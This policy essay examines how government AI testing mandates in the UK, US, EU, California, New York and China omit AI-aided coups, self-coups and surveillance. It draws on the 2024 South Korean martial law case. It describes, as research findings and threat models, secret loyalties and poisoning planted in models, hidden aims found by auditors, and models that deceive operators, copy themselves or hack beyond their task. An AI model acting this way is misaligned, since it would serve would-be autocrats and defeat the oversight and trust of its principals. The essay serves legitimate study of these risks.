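# Governments as AI Testers and as Possible Perpetrators of Power Concentration

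## Governments as testers, buyers and possible abusers of AI

Several governments now test advanced AI models through state testing institutes. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office also called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Governments also buy AI models for their armed forces, intelligence services and police. A government's leaders could use a model against their own citizens, to watch them, to take more power than the law allows, or to stay in office when they should have left.

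A government can test, buy and abuse the same AI model. Suppose an intelligence agency wants AI to sort intercepted messages. A state testing institute might examine the underlying model to find out whether it would help a terrorist make a pathogen. The agency, as buyer, would run an acceptance test to check that the system works as ordered, including whether it copes with slang and flags the messages an experienced analyst would flag. Then the agency's director, or the president who appointed the director, asks the system for the private messages of opposition legislators and of the judges hearing a case against the president. This would take the same skills the agency paid for. Neither test would show how the model would handle that request unless a tester had tried it.

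The danger is power concentration, in which a small group gains or keeps control over a society by escaping checks such as elections, courts and the need for other people's cooperation. Testers can use two kinds of evaluation to study it. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do or help a user do, such as finding thirty legislators' messages among ten million and working out where each legislator is spending the night. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do, including which requests it refuses. In this example, testers might check whether the model still does the task after the user explains that soldiers will arrest the legislators before a vote. A model's capability does not determine whether it will comply.

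Whether either test happens depends on the tester's mandate and on the commissioner. The mandate is the law, order, agreement or published agenda that sets which risks a testing body examines. The commissioner is whoever decides that a test is worth running, pays for it and receives the result. A company that tests its own product is the commissioner. For a state testing institute, the commissioner is usually some part of the government, and in the case of the intercepted messages, the government is also the customer and the possible culprit.

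### How AI could help someone seize a state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report published in April 2025 by Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They focus on AI that beats the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and they wrote that the systems of the time fell far short of this. They describe three risk factors.

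One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. Even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks to carry out orders, and any of them can stall or quit. Good enough AI could replace them with systems that obey one person. This could start without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario in the Forethought report, an army buys robot soldiers during a standoff with a rival power. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he should control the robots. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances.

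Another risk is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition trained into a model to advance one actor's interests. The head of an AI company could have each generation of AI systems build this loyalty into the next, until it reaches systems that an army buys and trusts. Forethought considers the risk greatest inside AI companies, although a government official or a foreign adversary could also be responsible. By 2025, researchers had built demonstration models with hidden aims, but the deception that developers could then train into a model was basic and easy to detect.

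The last is exclusive access, where a few people hold much stronger AI than everyone else. This one doesn't require robot soldiers. In another Forethought scenario, a head of state pulls all frontier AI development into a new agency and keeps its AI workforce for himself. He uses it to win elections, watch the population and bring selective lawsuits against opponents. He also stages a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and uses it to justify emergency powers. Eventually he dissolves the legislature.

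Forethought thinks the people most likely to try to concentrate power in this way are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The concern about the last two groups comes from the positions they hold, so it applies to any party in any country. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, which is a legitimate reason to ask that military AI obey their commands. Heads of state and military leaders may both be able to demand access to restricted models on national security grounds, and a company's employees would struggle to stop them. A war or a pandemic gives them a reason to deploy systems quickly. Governments also tend to have legal powers that they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully, including against chosen opponents. A leader may want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, such as carrying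 out a programme, and still have them available if later tempted to misuse them.

The scenarios are hypothetical, so the argument depends on whether each step is sound. One step can be checked against history. Forethought holds that people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders has been a crucial restraint on power, and that replacing those people with AI would remove it. A recent case shows that restraint in practice.

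### South Korea, December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, citing a threat from "anti-state forces". The opposition controlled the National Assembly, which has the constitutional power to demand an end to martial law. Yoon sent troops there, some by helicopter, and some broke windows to enter the main building. The Constitutional Court later found that he had told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough members had arrived for a vote. Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025) gives an unofficial translation of the ruling. Police sealed off the grounds, and some legislators climbed over the walls. The defence minister told the military's counterintelligence command to locate fourteen people, including the Speaker and party leaders, in case of arrests. Yoon phoned the deputy head of the intelligence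 service and told him to help. An AI model that sorts intercepted messages could do this kind of search quickly.

The Assembly voted anyway, within two and a half hours of the declaration, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Martial law ended about six hours after it began.

The vote could go ahead partly because some of the people who were supposed to prevent it held back. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes a colonel in the Capital Defense Command who refused three times to let the special forces' helicopters into Seoul's airspace because he had no clear account of their mission, which delayed them by more than 40 minutes. A commander in the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. In *Testing Democratic Resilience* (2025), the Seoul legal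 scholar Yoomin Won writes that soldiers and police generally carried out their illegal orders half-heartedly and that some actively resisted. The judges of the Constitutional Court attributed the speed of the vote to public resistance and, in Korea Pro's translation, "the passive execution of duties by the military and police".

The later trials make it harder to tell this as a story about brave officers. In August 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced the former commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade to ten years in prison for his part in the blockade, the Seoul daily Segye Ilbo (2026) reported. Another colonel, Cho Seong-hyun, had kept troops waiting on the far side of a bridge. One special prosecutor declined to charge him, judging that he had been passive or had in effect refused. A second team indicted him, as The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* relates,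 and his lawyers say that he was passive on purpose. In September 2026 a different panel of the same court jailed five senior commanders. The judges found that troops under one of them had used no direct physical force because field commanders and soldiers were passive and citizens resisted, according to Choi Ki-chul (2026) of the news site iNews24.

So refusal was only part of the restraint that worked in Seoul. Much of it came from slowness, vague orders, and people asking what exactly the mission was. A developer can train an AI system to refuse a flagrantly illegal order, and Forethought recommends that developers do this. But no developer sets out to build a system that acts slowly. Military buyers want prompt execution, which would remove the 40-minute delay.

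Automation could also make it harder to seize power. A military AI system that reliably refused to storm a parliament would be a stronger obstacle than an officer who doubted the order. Davidson, interviewed on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP in August 2025, described the loyalties of a future automated military as "up for grabs". Replacing soldiers removes one check on power, and whether AI systems provide another depends on what buyers specify and what testers examine.

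The South Korean courts have dealt severely with Yoon. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for offences that included using presidential security forces to resist arrest (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, Associated Press, 2026). He is appealing a life sentence for leading an insurrection. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to 23 years, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to try to provoke an incident that would justify martial law, as The Korea Times reported in *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term* (2026).

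### Coups, self-coups and entrenchment

Yoon already held the highest office in the country, so his attempt differs from the coup most people picture, in which people outside the leadership overthrow it. They are usually army officers, like General Augusto Pinochet in Chile in 1973, though in Forethought's scenarios they also include the chief executive of an AI company. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026, of which 472 were successful coups, 408 were failed attempts and 281 were conspiracies. On AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small faction can win. The plotters have to persuade the rest of the army that they have already won. They take the radio station and a few important buildings, announce that the generals are with them, and wait. If nobody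 contradicts them, a tenth of the forces may be enough, because each remaining officer assumes that the others have joined the coup.

In a self-coup, a leader who already holds office unlawfully seizes extra power. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that over half of self-coup attempts in democracies target the courts or the legislature. Their examples include President Kais Saied of Tunisia, who dismissed parliament in 2021 and was still in power three years later, and Donald Trump, who pressured officials to overturn the result of the 2020 US election.

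Entrenchment is slower. Office-holders make themselves hard to remove through steps that can each look lawful, such as appointing loyalist judges, lengthening their term of office or revising election law. In 2017 President Evo Morales of Bolivia obtained an extension of presidential term limits with the courts' approval. Chin and Wright think this may have damaged democracy but do not count it as a coup, because the procedure was constitutional. Davidson drew the line differently on AXRP. He used "executive coup" and "self-coup" interchangeably and gave Venezuela's long slide into authoritarian rule as the best example, though he conceded that the concept gets fuzzy when no single moment marks the break.

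Chin and Wright's distinction is the more useful one for designing tests. A model should plainly refuse a request to help drag legislators out of a chamber. A request to draft a bill on the retirement age of judges is harder to assess, because this is routine work for legislative staff but also a way for a government to remove hostile judges. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse of this kind overlaps with legal activity such as lobbying, and may show up only as a pattern over many sessions. The three cases also differ in the sitting government's position, since it is the victim of a coup by outsiders but its own leaders stand to gain from a self-coup or entrenchment.

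Elected leaders now threaten democracies more often than ordinary coups do. According to Chin and Wright, ordinary coups were the leading cause of democratic breakdown during the Cold War, but self-coups have been the leading cause since the early 1990s. They count 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the decade before they wrote. Incumbents have also led about 70% of democracies' slides towards autocracy since 1994, a figure that includes slow erosion as well as sudden breaks, though not every slide ends in breakdown.

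The trend in self-coups is less settled than this suggests. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) reported that they had nearly died out, with five in the 1990s and only one in any democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger. Much of the disagreement is probably due to definitions. Bermeo counted leaders who suspended the constitution outright, but only about one in five of the leaders in Chin and Wright's data suspended or annulled theirs. The two counts also cover different years. Goldsmith's *Power Grabs from the Top* (2024) reviewed eight international datasets and arrived at 147 self-coups worldwide between 1950 and 2022, but it found significant discrepancies between the datasets, so any single figure deserves some caution.

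In Chin and Wright's data, more than four out of five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeed, compared with about half of traditional coups. The failures mostly come when military and party elites defect, as they did in Seoul, where 18 members of Yoon's own party joined the vote to end martial law. Reluctant soldiers may still protect democracies by deterring attempts, since leaders presumably try only when they expect to win. The data cannot include attempts that presidents never made because they doubted the army would go along. Davidson thinks this doubt is very strong in the United States, where military personnel are firmly opposed to breaking the law. If he is right, obedient military AI might mainly increase the number of attempts and leave the success rate much as before.

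Attempts at entrenchment also have a mixed record. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) compares five democracies that survived an incumbent's attempt to dismantle them with similar ones that did not.

In two of the three cases, the people who would benefit from a model's help lead the government that commissions the official tests. According to the interest explanation, which builds on this, testing mandates omit power concentration because the people who write the mandates could gain from the untested capability, or at least would gain nothing from testing it.

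## Which risks official testing mandates name

The interest explanation assumes that official testing mandates omit power concentration, and they mostly do. No published testing mandate of the British or American executive lists coups, self-coups or entrenchment among the things its testers look for. But there are exceptions, the clearest being an official code under the European Union's AI Act, which names "concentration of power" in an appendix. Governments also keep part of their testing secret, which limits what outsiders can conclude from the published lists.

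Terms such as "misuse" and "national security" can cover almost any risk, so deciding which risks a text names takes some judgement. A fair rule is to count a risk as named only if the text identifies the act, such as watching citizens or seizing power, or the kind of person who would gain from it. By that rule, "cyber misuse" does not name political surveillance, even though criminal hackers and secret police need many of the same skills.

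### The British lists

AISI's founding text is *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper rather than a statute, which the UK's Conservative government under Rishi Sunak presented to Parliament. AISI is not a regulator, companies share information with it voluntarily, and it has no responsibility for decisions to release a model. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan, who set up the institute as technology secretary, warned that AI could "further concentrate unaccountable power into the hands of a few", which is close to a definition of power concentration.

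The warning does not reappear in the list of tests. The paper gives four areas for AISI's early evaluations:

- Dual-use capabilities, which "malicious actors" could turn to cybercrime, biological or chemical science, disinformation campaigns or getting hold of weapons.
- Societal impacts, including psychological harm, privacy harms, manipulation, bias, discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.
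- System safety and security, meaning whether a model's safeguards hold up when someone attacks them.
- Loss of control, for example a model that deceives its operators or copies itself.

Of these areas, privacy and democracy come closest to covering power concentration. A tester assigned to them could have examined whether a model will track a journalist for a ministry. But the paper treats societal impacts as existing harms that grow as AI spreads, and it proposes to study them partly after release, through usage data and incident reports. That approach suits harms like biased advice from a chatbot, but it suits a self-coup badly because the incident report would come after the coup had happened.

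The current list dates from after Labour took office. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Privacy harms and effects on democracy, both explicit items in 2023, are not separate domains. The institute says it chose "the most critical risks which governments have a role in addressing" and may change the list as it hears from governments, society and the national security community.

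Some of the domains come close to covering power concentration. One is criminal misuse, where AISI tests whether models comply with requests for help with crime. Its staff and other government partners wrote a set of questions, some openly harmful and some ambiguous, then added reworded versions and put them all to a range of models. A language model graded each answer as substantial help, unsubstantial help or a refusal. This is a propensity evaluation, and the same method would work for a request for help reading a judge's messages. Unlawful interception is a crime in Britain, as is much of what a self-coup involves, so the question set could already contain such requests. The only example AISI gives is about embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing. AISI develops the scenarios behind this work with the Home Office, the police and national security partners, and describes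 them as criminal activity that could harm UK citizens.

The agenda also covers something close to a secret loyalty. AISI's safeguards team studies "model poisoning", in which an attacker tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to control the actions or goals of an otherwise harmless system. Detecting this is much the same technical problem as detecting a loyalty planted by a company's chief executive or a government official. But the agenda classifies model poisoning as an attack by third parties, which excludes the developer and the customer.

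Human influence is the domain with the most obvious political use. AISI runs laboratory studies of persuasion, and it lists subtle influence on people's views "for commercial or political ends" among the dangers. A persuasive model would be valuable to a government that wanted to stay in office, an opposition party or a foreign power, and the agenda does not single out any of them.

The AI Security Institute's website lists a shorter set of example research areas, which adds alignment and control to the topics above. Power concentration is not among them either, so AISI's public descriptions give no sign that it has since taken up the subject.

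### The American lists

CAISI's founding text, a June 2025 press statement by US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick, is shorter still. In it he renamed the office and told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The statement lists these only as examples, so CAISI could add others. But it would have to argue that any added risk was demonstrable, which is harder for a seizure of power that has not happened than for a software vulnerability that a model has just found.

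Lutnick also asked CAISI to look for backdoors, covert malicious behaviour and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. This covers one kind of secret loyalty, in which a model quietly serves a foreign government. CAISI acted on the request in September 2025, when it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that measured, among other things, how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. An American testing office can therefore examine a government's influence over a model. Watching for foreign influence is ordinary security work, but the statement contains no matching instruction to examine American officials' influence over American models.

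CAISI's agreements with companies do not visibly fill the gap. Under the earliest agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, access to major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not cover all frontier companies. Outsiders cannot tell from the agreements which risks the testers examined.

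The list of named risks was already short under President Joe Biden. His Executive Order 14110, which he signed in October 2023 and Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025, required reports on the testing of "dual-use foundation models". Its definition of these models gave three examples of the danger: help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. Other parts of the order dealt with privacy and civil rights in government use of AI, but the definition did not mention a government misusing a model.

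Trump's own testing order, Executive Order 14409, is narrower. He signed it on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the treasury, war and homeland security secretaries 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director and other officials.

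Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come before the public release. The Congressional Research Service takes these partners to include critical infrastructure companies. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order rules out using this scheme to require a licence for new models.

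*New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the classified layer had no equivalent in the Commerce Department's earlier arrangements. The classified layer also gives a central role to the NSA, whose other main job is intercepting foreign communications. The NSA is probably the best-qualified body in the US government to judge whether a model can break into a network, but it is also an obvious customer for such a model.

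Another section of the order tells the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting "anyone" who uses AI to break into computers, including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully and then put it to an unlawful purpose. That wording would cover an official who had an AI agent steal opposition legislators' messages. But the section is about prosecution after the act, by an attorney general whom the president appoints, and it does not call for testing models for this kind of misuse.

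Executive Order 14409's benchmark is narrow, so its omission of power concentration does not by itself suggest that a president hopes to gain from that risk. The benchmark also omits pathogens and nerve agents, among other risks, and those offer a president no obvious benefit. The order came amid concern about models that find and exploit software vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed, and its contents match that concern.

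The companies' promises to the White House follow the same pattern. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

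The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as risk areas. The companies also agree to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, after several of them disclosed such incidents. The accord does not list surveillance, coups or entrenchment among these risks. A company could interpret the word "alignment" to include a search for secret loyalties. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties, though Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, noted that it leaves room for future "laws or regulations".

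Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Some of those groups may well raise government abuse of power, but consulting them does not amount to a mandate to test for it.

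### Laws that make companies test

Legislators can also make companies test their own models, and the law then determines which risks a company must consider.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess "systemic risks". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

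- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The last of these includes using persuasion or deception on large populations or important decision-makers, and the code mentions damage to democratic processes as a possible result. A government's propaganda campaign would count if its effect were large enough.

An appendix to the same chapter goes further, giving examples of other risks that signatories must consider where appropriate. These include risks to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, and risks from "concentration of power", which the code does not limit to companies or to governments. This is the clearest exception among the official texts, and it weakens any claim that official bodies have failed to think of power concentration.

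The code requires companies to assess the four specified risks whatever they think of them. For the other risks, a company lists candidates and decides which ones its model could create on a systemic scale, and only those go forward to full assessment and evaluation. A company must therefore consider power concentration, but it can stop there if it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, so the code doesn't guarantee that anyone runs a test. The company sends its reasoning to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and the public may see no more than a summary.

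Independent experts led the drafting of the code on behalf of the Commission, which commands no army, police force or intelligence service. Under the interest explanation, such a body should find it easier to name the risk. But this is a single case, and experts who had spent months on a long list of harms might have included this one whoever they worked for.

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or anyone else, and these are the settings of Forethought's scenarios. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public still has to evaluate it if an army also buys it, but a version built only for the army is exempt. The act does restrict civilian surveillance. It bans the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases and allows police to use live facial recognition in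 public places only in limited circumstances. These rules bind governments directly, which none of the testing mandates does, but they regulate what an agency may do with a system and do not require a test of whether the model would refuse.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". Under the Act's definition, a single incident must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage to or loss of property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

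Suppose an AI model had helped Yoon impose martial law by locating the fourteen people on the defence minister's list and planning the blockade of the National Assembly. Nobody died on the actual night, and the damage was mostly broken windows. The model would have been working under human direction and its user's control. If the plan had succeeded, South Korea might have lost its democracy without an incident that met SB 53's definition.

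The statute also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, much as the AI Act excludes military and national security systems. The reason is more likely constitutional than self-interested, since a state has little power to regulate federal agencies and California's legislators had nothing obvious to gain by shielding the federal government. The exclusion could cover surveillance that Congress has authorised, or a step towards entrenchment that is lawful by itself, but not a self-coup, which is unlawful by definition.

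New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's original version set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage. It covered weapons of mass destruction and crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the act close to California's definition of catastrophic risk. Neither version covers an official who uses a model to stay in office.

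### A Senate bill and a Chinese standard

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025 by US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, comes closer to naming concentration of power as a risk. It would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part. The programme would gather data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which the bill defines to include a significant erosion of civil liberties, loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and weaponisation by foreign adversaries.

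Mass surveillance of citizens would surely count as an erosion of civil liberties, and so would the arrest of legislators. However, the bill lists this erosion in the same item as economic competition and labour markets, and does not specify whose conduct the testers should consider. The energy secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would run the tests. The Department of Energy would also draw up options for overseeing superintelligence, including nationalisation, which is uncomfortably close to Forethought's scenario of a head of state who pulls frontier AI into a single agency. The bill is only a proposal, and no testing body works under it. It is useful here mainly because it shows that politicians of both American parties can put civil liberties into a testing mandate when they sit in a legislature, a frequent target of self-coups.

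China has gone furthest in naming the overthrow of a government as a risk to test for. Under its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services, companies must test their models against a list of 31 risks, with incitement to subvert state power near the top. They must compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. These rules protect the sitting government from what citizens might read or write. They do not require companies to test whether a model would help that government abuse its power, for example by watching its opponents.

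| Text | Legal basis | Risk domains | Surveillance, coups or entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, AISI's founding paper | Policy paper; no statutory powers | Dual-use capabilities; societal impacts; system safety and security; loss of control | Not as test subjects; lists privacy harms and impacts on democracy |
| AI Security Institute, research agenda | Agenda of an institute inside a government department | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse; autonomous systems; societal resilience; human influence | Not among the six domains; influence for political ends comes closest |
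| CAISI's founding statement and company agreements | Commerce secretary's statement; voluntary agreements | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical weapons; backdoors and influence in adversaries' systems | No; covers loyalty to foreign governments |
| Executive Order 14409, Federal Register | Presidential order; voluntary for developers | Advanced cyber capabilities | No |
| White House accord, Mascellino | Voluntary commitment by six companies | Cybersecurity; biosecurity; chemical threats; unintended hacking | No |
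| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to compliance with the AI Act | Chemical to nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation | "Concentration of power" in an appendix, as a risk to consider |
| California's SB 53 | State law | Help with chemical to nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | No; excludes lawful federal activity |
| New York's RAISE Act | State law, in force from January 2027 | Close to California's list | No |
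| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposal in the US Senate | Loss of control; foreign weaponisation; critical infrastructure; others | Erosion of civil liberties |
| China's generative AI requirements | Official technical requirements | 31 risks, mostly concerning content | Subversion of the state, but not abuse by it |

The British list of risks and the US executive branch's list name much the same threats: criminals, terrorists, foreign states, and models acting out of control. Neither includes users who work for their own governments and have plausible reasons for their requests.

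### What secret testing could hide

Government testers may test for risks that their mandates do not name. The AI Security Institute writes in its agenda that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. It gives no details of its dual-use science work and describes the topics it publishes as a sample. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

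The American benchmark is even more opaque. The administration had settled the details by 3 August 2026. Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that the tests would measure hacking capabilities, but that the official did not immediately explain what metrics the government would use or how it would report results. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. By then the big companies had read it, while open-source developers had mostly missed the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it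 was still unpublished on 10 September.

The known secret testing programmes have stated subjects other than help with a self-coup. AISI withholds its work on dual-use science, where publishing a test might teach someone to make a weapon. The NSA's benchmark covers cyber capabilities, and Executive Order 14409 would not cover a test of whether a model will draft a decree dissolving parliament. Testers could still run one in secret under some other authority. A foreign intelligence service has an ordinary reason to study how a dictator abroad might use AI against his opponents, and may already have done so without considering its own government.

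The published tests also measure some of the relevant skills under other names. AISI has built more than 80 automated cyber evaluations, which include intelligence and reconnaissance tasks. A model that does well on them is probably also better at getting into an opposition leader's email, but its score doesn't show whether it would do so for a minister who cites national security. These tests also may not capture the more routine abilities that a self-coup needs, such as sifting millions of messages or doing the work of clerks who have walked out.

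The risk domains that the British and American executives have published for their testers do not include coups, self-coups or entrenchment. The EU's code names power concentration but does not require a test for it in every case. Neither statement covers the institutes in Japan, Canada, Singapore and elsewhere, which have their own programmes. The claim that no government has ever tested a model for help with these acts is much weaker than either statement, because it depends on files that outsiders cannot read, and one declassified report could refute it.

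## Why a government may not commission tests of its own possible misuse

According to the interest explanation, a government might not commission tests of its own possible misuse of AI because it would prefer not to have the evidence. This explanation rests on three premises. First, the people who write a testing mandate control what the testers examine. Second, those people, or the leaders they answer to, would lose something, or at least gain nothing, from a test of whether AI would help with domestic surveillance or a self-coup. Third, they act on that interest, consciously or not, more than on a sense of duty, fear of the next government or pressure from their own staff.

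### The argument about secret loyalties

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, published in 2026 by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US technology think tank, is the clearest statement of the argument, though it addresses the narrower problem of who would notice if a model that federal officials rely on had a secret loyalty. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue that if the model favoured the company that built it, the executive branch would have "every incentive" to find out, and CAISI, the NSA and the military's technical teams could all look. The same goes for a model that favoured a foreign state. But officials have no such incentive to look for a loyalty to themselves. According to the article, every US body now in a position to evaluate frontier models is part of the executive branch, so nobody with the right access has a reason to look for a loyalty to that branch's leaders.

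Access matters because hidden aims are hard to find from outside. Dillingham and his co-authors describe an experiment in which auditors examined a model that its makers had deliberately given a secret aim. Those who could inspect the model's weights and training data found the aim, but a team that could only question the model did not.

The executive branch also has the means to create such a loyalty. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips that companies train on, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can bring antitrust cases. Officials may never need to give an order, because a company may adjust its model unasked if it expects faster approval for a model the White House likes. FAI calls evaluation "dual-use" because officials who can check a model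 for hidden loyalties can use the same access to shape its behaviour.

The article's example of government pressure is from the pandemic, when Biden administration officials pushed social media platforms to remove posts the officials considered misinformation. A district court and an appeals court found that this probably amounted to unconstitutional coercion. The Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs had no standing to sue, so it did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

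This argument is about incentives, and Dillingham and colleagues do not claim that any administration has planted a loyalty in a model. They overstate the secrecy of the executive's evaluations by calling them classified, since CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models. They claim only that an official lacks an incentive to look for a loyalty to that same official. A defence secretary might be very keen to know whether the army's models favour the director of an intelligence agency. The conflict of interest is therefore greatest for a president or prime minister, who can dismiss most of the people who might look.

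Ordinary conflict-of-interest rules do not help much when a government tests for its own possible misuse of AI. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a paper on outside bodies that would check AI companies, notes that disclosure and recusal can manage an evaluator's financial conflicts, but that political conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A ministry cannot remove its conflict the way an auditor can by selling shares in the company it audits, because the ministry is part of the government.

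### From loyalties to capabilities

Most of the tests missing from official mandates would measure whether a model can pick thirty legislators' messages out of ten million, and whether it will do so when a minister asks, rather than whether it has secret loyalties. Extending FAI's argument to these tests only partly works.

A government has an ordinary security reason to test whether a model can track people, whatever its leaders privately hope, because foreign spies, criminal gangs and stalkers could use that ability too. A hidden loyalty to the president, by contrast, benefits the president and his allies. A minister also has more to fear from a test for loyalty than from a test for capability. If testers found that a model was loyal to the head of government, there would be a scandal, because somebody must have put the loyalty there or let it in. Finding that a model can sort intercepted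 messages by political opinion would show that it is good at understanding text, without implicating anyone.

In one respect, the argument is stronger for message sifting than for secret loyalties. A leader can benefit from a secret loyalty only if someone takes the trouble and risk of planting it, but capable AI can sift messages without anyone adding that ability. The conflict of interest therefore exists in any government that uses capable AI, even if its leaders have never thought about it.

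The remedies also differ. Developers who find a loyalty in a model can try to train it out or discard the model. They cannot easily remove a model's ability to read and sort messages without ruining the model for ordinary analysts, so the safeguard will usually be to make it refuse harmful requests. These refusals restrain a government only if they apply to government users. If an agency can buy a version without them, its leaders lose nothing when testers call for stricter safeguards in the public version, so they have little reason to obstruct the test.

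Propensity evaluations are closer to FAI's case. Testing whether a model obeys a minister who wants a judge's private messages is in effect testing whom the model serves. If it obeys, the finding is awkward for a government that asked for an obedient model, even if its reasons were innocent.

### No reason to test, or a reason not to

The interest explanation has a weak version and a strong version. In the weak version, officials have no reason to commission the test. Staff and money are short, and the test would not protect officials from anything they fear, so other work always takes priority. These officials would neglect the test but probably accept the results if someone else provided them. In the strong version, officials would resist testing because the result could harm their interests.

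Sociologists have studied something like the weak version under the name "undone science", meaning research that campaigners or civil society groups think valuable but nobody funds or finishes. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, argue that elites set the agenda for both public and private funders, so research tends to follow elite assumptions and interests even when nobody suppresses the alternatives. They add that "it is only a tendency", because elites disagree among themselves, funders differ, scientists have some independence, and some projects need little money. Each of those exceptions applies to AI testing. For example, a university group with paid access to a commercial model could already run many of the missing tests.

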